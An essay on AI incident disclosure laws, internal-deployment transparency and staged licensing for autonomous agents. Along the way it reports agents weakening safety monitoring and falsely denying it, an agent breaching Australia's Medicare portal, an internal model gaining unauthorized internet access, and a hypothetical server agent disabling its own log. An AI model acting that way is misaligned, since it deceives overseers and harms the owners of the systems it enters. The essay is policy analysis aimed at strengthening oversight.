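By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. It is less clear who first noticed each case. Many probably fell below SB 53's threshold for the same reasons as the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI was also under pressure from investigators. California's investigation had begun in September, and news of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before Bonta announced his subpoena. A company that expects investigators to obtain its records has a good reason to publish first. OpenAI may also have needed time to search its logs and understand what had happened, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish a slow but honest review from reluctance to disclose.

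On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases that closely resemble the server agent's. ABC News reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The server company has not yet reported a fault it couldn't explain.

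That case fits SB 53's fourth kind of incident better than the server agent's missing log does, because it involved a false denial. OpenAI would still have to report it only if the agent's behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Information Age* reported in November that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

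Regardless of who first noticed the breach, the government whose system was affected went about three months without a chance to respond, check what the agent had reached, or look for other damage. This delay is worse than a late press release because the people running the system needed the information.

The American state laws would have done little to help. The reported effects were far below their thresholds, and under California's law, incident reports go to state officials, who may pass them to other American authorities but have no duty to warn a foreign government. Australia's data breach rules generally require the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a breach, but it can't do so if it doesn't know about the breach. A duty to tell the owner of any system an agent enters without permission, regardless of the size of the damage, would address this directly.

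### Use inside the company

Most public disclosure duties begin when a developer releases a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition. A developer could therefore have thousands of copies of a model writing code and running experiments for months before it had to publish anything about that model. The main duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act's introductory text indicates that they don't cover some purely internal uses.

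These gaps matter because a model with access to the company's code and computers could weaken safety research, corrupt the data used to train its successor or help someone steal the weights. If the model influences its successor, a fault could spread before anyone outside the company knows that the first model exists.

The state laws partly cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage its risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The duty to report critical incidents also applies to internal use.

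The summaries sent to officials are a weaker safeguard than they seem. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does little assessment has little to report. In California, a developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule by telling the state, while in New York officials must agree to the schedule.

#### What researchers want developers to disclose

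*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions to fill this gap. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise a company could stop answering questions about its most influential internal model as soon as it released that model.

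| Subject | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few benchmarks, and their share of internal computing |
| Usage | What work they do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors them, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
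| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company would respond to worrying behaviour |

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. For example, a company that had just given its models control of a training run would have to report it promptly. If nothing had changed since the last report, the company could mostly refer back to it. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. This could protect trade secrets and avoid giving attackers a guide to the safeguards. It might also stop companies from speeding up because a rival had revealed a large increase in internal computing.

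Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions that they think would place little burden on companies: what worrying behaviour the company monitors for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training system an expert reviews. None of these questions covers incidents that have already happened. The server company could truthfully answer the first by saying that it monitors for log tampering and would investigate any case, without mentioning that it had already found two. They also say elsewhere in the paper that disclosing recent internal incidents would be useful, and a regulator would do well to add a fifth question about them.

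The paper also acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. It argues that companies have only weak reasons to mislead, because officials can later use their published frameworks as evidence against them. That seems too optimistic, because the deception may never be discovered and developers can avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

Direct access provides more convincing evidence than a questionnaire. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of this risk. Both projects depended on the companies' cooperation, so a developer with more to hide could have declined.

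### Voluntary candour and legal duty

The legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, though not all had done so consistently. The law now requires them to publish these frameworks and makes breaking the promises in them punishable. Its newest reporting channels send information to officials rather than the public.

| Disclosure | Did state law require it? | What the public can see |
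|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Yes, in California since January 2026, though major developers already published many | Published versions, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, in California since January 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Critical incident reports | Yes, in California since January 2026 | Yearly anonymised information, from 2027 |
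| METR's access to Anthropic's withheld examples | No | METR's conclusions |
| OpenAI's 19 cases | Probably not for most | OpenAI's accounts |

Much of the most revealing public evidence from 2026 therefore came from disclosures that state law probably didn't require. The confidential reports may contain more, so this doesn't show that the law achieved little. Voluntary disclosures aren't necessarily generous, since companies may publish to get ahead of investigators, journalists or victims.

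Nobody knows how many findings developers have kept to themselves. As with device recalls, the company that looks hardest for problems may report the most, so OpenAI's 19 cases don't establish that its agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published none.

Officials could roughly estimate the share of incidents a developer reports by checking its reports against incidents that outsiders find independently. If security researchers and affected companies found 20 reportable incidents, and the developer had already reported 12 of them, the share would be 60% for that group. The share for all incidents could be much lower, because outsiders are more likely to notice a break-in at a government portal than a log that goes missing inside the developer.

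## Staged licences for autonomous AI: proposals, design and objections

The American disclosure laws let developers decide whether to release a model. Several recent proposals would give part of that decision to someone else. These proposals would work best if AI resembled the products that approval regimes already handle, but it differs from them in important ways.

### Do the conditions for approval hold?

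Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval is workable because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, reviewers can measure the risk, outsiders can see that testing takes place, and officials can enforce the limits they set. In 2024, they thought that AI might not yet meet these conditions but could in the future. In late 2026, the makers of the largest models are easy to identify, but the other conditions are only partly met.

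A drug regulator approves a molecule, which is the same in every pill. The server agent consists of a model, its instructions, some software tools and the passwords that customers give it, and a change to any of these could make it more dangerous. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine than in a drug trial, where thousands of patients can take the same molecule, because a month of incident reports might cover four versions of an agent. A staged licence can help by covering the agent's permissions as well as its model. An inspector can check whether the agent has a password that lets it delete files, even if nobody can predict exactly how the model will behave. The regulator still needs a rule for how much of the old version's record carries over to the new one after an update.

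Staging stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing weights therefore needs a yes-or-no decision. The regulator could require a period of use on the developer's own servers first, but that would reveal little about what people do with a model after removing its safeguards.

Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and trials are often large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell describe two harder situations that may apply to AI. In one, which the economist Frank Knight analysed in 1921, people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. In the other, they can't even list the outcomes. People can also be tempted to treat the worst harm on record as the worst possible. Staged use would give a regulator figures for common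 faults, such as failed updates, but not for disasters that have never occurred.

Evidence from real use can also correct for models that behave better when they detect a test. But an agent might similarly behave better while a person approves each command, so a good record at one stage may not predict its behaviour at the next.

Drug trials are much easier to observe than the server company's private tests, because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know when one is under way. Staging moves some of the testing to customers' machines, where people outside the company can watch, but it doesn't reveal what the company tested beforehand. Supervision also takes staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, gives a budget of $15 million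 for CAISI, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. At $300,000 a person, that would pay for 50 specialists, with nothing left for computers.

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice an unreported attempt. Enforcement would be harder if cheaper methods let small developers catch up, or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules. But stricter rules can also spread, as when Europe, which once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States, moved towards the American standard.

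Unlike an abandoned drug, which can sit safely on a shelf, an unreleased AI model can be stolen or cause harm itself. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. A licence that began at release would not have covered this incident, so internal use needs its own checks. Some proposals would require developers to deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that this would help, because public use may not show what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

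### Five proposals

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes starting checks before a developer trains a model. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create a security review agency. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sexton wants mandatory vetting, and OpenAI wants limits on how capable models can become.

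| Proposal | Who would decide | What the decision would rest on | What could change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification from before training | A federal regulator | An agreed list of requirements, with an experiment for each | Duties continue after release |
| Security review agency | A new agency with its own legal powers | A standard evaluation of security risks | Emergency remedies in proportion to the problem |
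| FINRA-style body | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Up to 30 days of tests for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | Voluntary review becomes a condition of US deployment |
| Third Way's vetting | CAISI or licensed private auditors | An overall judgment of whether the model is safe to release | Decisions are time-limited and reversible where possible |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Limits loosen as safety methods improve |

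*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the most detailed procedure. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission to train. To get it, the developer would supply details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will develop, and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would get a "deployment card" stating the conditions for its legal use.

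Agreeing on the experiments in advance makes it harder for a developer to run many tests and submit only the best results. The forecast also helps, because a model far more capable than its developer predicted deserves a closer look even if it passes. But the server agent would pass unless the requirements included never disabling its log. The proposal follows the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft, under which the 737 MAX was approved before its two fatal crashes. *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements among its five main challenges, along with unauthorised use inside the company.

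One advantage of Hassabis's plan is that developers might accept it. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the industry funding to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to write safety standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

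Sexton's version comes closest to staged approval, since organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get a model first. Sexton is less satisfied with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which would rely on licensed private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The server agent's two bad runs would hardly count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so under the 72-hour rule an auditor could know about them for months without having to tell the government.

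The agency Rasser proposes would matter most after someone finds a fault. Rasser argues that the government now has only blunt tools, such as the export controls behind the June shutdown. If a regulator could instead require human approval before each of the server agent's commands, the company would have much less to fear from reporting the missing logs.

#### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting in *People must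 remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to no limits at all.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures.

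Those figures suggest that any such limits would have to work quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If each limit on log perplexity were 0.15 below the last, developers would have taken almost seven years to move from one limit to the next at the old rate, and would take just under a year at the new one.

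Replying on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. First, perplexity reflects only what a model learns from text in the first stage of training, not what it gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on a measure of overall capability, 137 to 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first. Second, developers could change their training in ways that worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model. Third, the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

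Kaplan would also track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track the share of work on building new models that AI does, and whether monitoring is improving.

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether an agent switches off its log. Capability limits could determine which models need a licence, while a staged licence sets what each agent may do. The exchange led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish figures that developers rarely share, though neither company was admitting a fault. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, and Anthropic released its own 12 days later.

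### A licence for the server agent

The illustrative licence below uses invented limits. Before the first stage, the company registers all its tests and gives the regulator the results, including the two bad runs. It also moves the activity log to a separate system that the agent can't reach.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What the company must report | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
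| Read-only use | Read settings and logs for 20 customers, and recommend changes | All registered test results, and an outside attempt to make the agent leak data or change a system | Any attempt to get around its limits, within 24 hours | Cut off its access and let engineers work without it |
| Human approval | Run a command after a person approves it | 3,000 recommendations that engineers have checked | Rejected commands monthly, and serious failures within 24 hours | Return to read-only use |
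| Limited independent action | Carry out listed, reversible tasks for up to 200 customers | 30,000 proposed tasks with no serious failure, and a tested explanation of the log fault | Serious failures and near misses within 24 hours, and total tasks monthly | Stop independent action automatically and return to human approval |
| Broad independent action | Choose and carry out most maintenance tasks, but never change its own log or permissions | A year of independent work, outside tests of rare situations, and a safety case | The same, plus immediate notice to the owner of any system it enters without permission | Return to the listed tasks, with the licence lapsing after a year unless the regulator renews it |

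Even with read-only access, the agent could cause harm by sending a customer's passwords to someone else. The licence therefore has to restrict where the agent can send data as well as what it can change.

Human approval protects customers only if people read the commands. A tired engineer who has approved 200 good commands may approve the next one without reading it. The company could test for this by occasionally inserting a bad command that software would block even if the engineer approved it. If engineers approve 40 out of 100 such commands, the stage is much less safe than it looks, and the regulator should know that before relying on it.

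The company should also have to count harm that its staff prevented. Suppose the agent proposes deleting a database and an engineer stops it. The licence should treat that as a serious failure when the company applies to let the agent act independently, because the agent would have caused harm on its own, and leaving such cases out would make a dangerous agent look safe if its engineers were careful.

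The fallback depends on customers being able to do the work themselves. After the agent has acted independently for a year, a customer may have no engineers left who know its network. The licence could require customers to keep working backups and to practise running without the agent twice a year.

Under this licence, the company can tell the regulator about the two bad runs without losing its first customers. It can sell read-only use, and then supervised use, while it looks for the cause. Moving the log out of reach prevents this failure but doesn't reveal its cause, which might produce other failures. The company therefore has to find the cause before the agent acts alone. If it never does, the agent stays under human approval. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator would have to publish this rule in advance, and the company would have to risk losing every stage if it hid the runs.

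### What 30,000 clean tasks prove

The third stage requires 30,000 tasks because of a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an agent fails at a rate p, independently on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n tasks without a failure, a regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 tasks.

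One serious failure raises the number of tasks needed for the same conclusion to about 47,000. As with other tests that are easy to repeat, a company could keep restarting the count until it got a run with no serious failures, so it should have to tell the regulator whenever it starts a count.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. If the agent performs a million tasks a month, it could still cause up to 100 serious failures in that time. The calculation also covers only the failures that someone notices. If monitoring catches half of all failures, the upper limit on the true rate rises to 1 in 5,000.

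**Updates** weaken the inference because the record strictly applies only to the version that produced it. Suppose the agent does 5,000 tasks a month and the company updates it monthly. Each version has at most 5,000 clean tasks, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700. Combining the records of six versions assumes that no update made the agent worse. A regulator might accept that assumption after a change to the agent's menus, but not after the company retrains the model.

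The tasks can change too. If 29,000 of the tasks were simple restarts and 1,000 were database transfers, the limit for transfers would be about 1 in 330. A company that wants to start serving hospitals would need evidence from hospitals.

Tasks may also fail together. Suppose the 30,000 tasks come from 30 customers, and a fault depends entirely on how a customer has set up its network. The regulator then has only 30 independent cases, and can conclude only that the fault affects fewer than about one customer in ten.

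The move from human approval to independent action is particularly difficult because someone was checking the agent's work during all 30,000 tasks. The company could let the agent act alone on sealed copies of customers' systems, although the agent might recognise a copy. Letting the agent start with a few reversible tasks on its own is safer than trusting its earlier record completely.

The rule is almost useless for rare disasters. A disaster that happens once in a million tasks has about a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 tasks, but at a million tasks a month it would happen about once a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tasks without a disaster, and nobody should risk lives to collect that evidence. The licence has to prevent such disasters by limiting what the agent can reach.

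### Objections and replies

#### Delay

New frontier models appear every few months, while a regulator can take years to approve a product. Sexton, who supports vetting, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. If each stage of the server agent's licence took six months, the agent would be licensed for broad independent action after 18 months, when its model would be several generations old. Attackers wouldn't wait for a licence, so they would have newer models than the people defending the servers.

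Stages can shorten the wait for the first useful product, because read-only use needs less evidence than full release. The licence can measure a stage in tasks as well as months. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would reach 30,000 in a month. Regulators also need deadlines, and the law has to specify what happens when they miss one. *Certified Safe* explains that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a regulator missed its deadline for an AI agent, the law could let the company begin read-only use but not let the agent act independently.

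This shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. A developer that retrains its model every three months could spend much of its time earning the same permission again. A regulator could count the old version's record towards approval of the new one, but it would have to accept weaker evidence.

#### An advantage for large firms

A licence meant to control the most powerful companies could end up protecting them from competition. A company handling 10,000 tasks a day could reach 30,000 tasks in three days, while a start-up handling 50 a day would need 600 days. If outside tests and paperwork cost $5 million, that is 0.025% of yearly revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 50% for a start-up earning $10 million. Large developers also have staff to negotiate the standards.

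It would be better to match the evidence required of a firm to how much its agent may do than to exempt small firms, because a small firm's agent can also delete a hospital's records. A start-up with 3,000 clean tasks has shown that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the upper bound for a company with 30,000. The regulator could let the start-up's agent perform a tenth as many independent tasks, which would keep the maximum expected number of failures the same. Shared testing tools, paid for by the industry as the Council on Foreign Relations suggests, would cut costs further.

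Some advantage would remain. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better when an industry has few firms, because officials can watch them more easily. A regulator may therefore find it convenient to have fewer firms, which is a good reason to give another body, such as a competition authority, a say in the rules.

#### Political misuse

Officials could use a four-stage licence to punish a company they dislike, by refusing approval at any stage or withdrawing permission at any time. They could use the company's own reports as the excuse, so a developer that expects this has a strong reason not to report anything it could hide.

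Rasser replies that the government already has this kind of power and uses it without a proper process. In the June shutdown, it acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product, which Rasser considers a clear case of regulatory capture. A licensing law could require published criteria, the same tests for every developer and written reasons for each decision. It could also make emergency orders expire after 14 days unless a court extended them.

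Private auditors might be somewhat independent of politicians, but Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act would still leave the order to the Commerce Secretary. He also notes that auditors paid by developers could end up approving systems without real scrutiny. No design can stop a determined president from appointing loyal officials. Published standards would at least make favouritism easier to prove, because a suspended company could point to a rival with the same results and a better licence.

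#### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Requiring a licence to publish model weights, or to offer a program that only produces text, might be unconstitutional on similar grounds. A regulator that could hold back a model until it gave acceptable answers would have great influence over what Americans read. China's registration tests already check chatbots for banned political content.

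But courts also distinguish between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The server agent's licence would therefore be easier to defend in court when it limits independent actions, such as deleting a customer's database, than when it limits read-only advice.

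The law could also borrow safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court limited film licensing. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to stop a film. An AI regulator could face the same duties whenever it restricted a model's output. It is harder to predict how courts would treat model weights, which can be both a research publication and a working tool. A law controlling their publication would need to define narrowly the dangerous abilities it was meant to contain.

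#### Early exposure and difficult withdrawal

Other critics would say that staged licences are too lenient. Early customers take part in an experiment, as do the people whose records are on their servers, who haven't been asked. By the time trouble appears, withdrawing approval would cut the company's revenue, disrupt customers who depend on the agent, and require officials to admit that they approved it too soon. Drug companies' overdue studies show that missing evidence can arrive slowly once a product is on sale. The promise of later checks can also tempt a regulator to accept weaker evidence at the start. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe harms may leave conditions that are hard to escape, so a regulator might not get a chance to apply what it learns from its mistakes.

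The licence can limit most of this exposure for the server agent. If the first 20 customers could each lose at most $1 million, the total loss would be at most $20 million, and the company could set that sum aside before it starts. Because permission ends unless the regulator renews it, the company can't keep selling the agent just by prolonging a dispute. Customers who have practised working without the agent will find it easier to give up.

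None of this is enough for an agent that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that could copy itself beyond its developer's control. Even a trial with 20 customers would be too large. For such agents, the regulator should make a yes-or-no decision before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the agent outside a sealed test environment.
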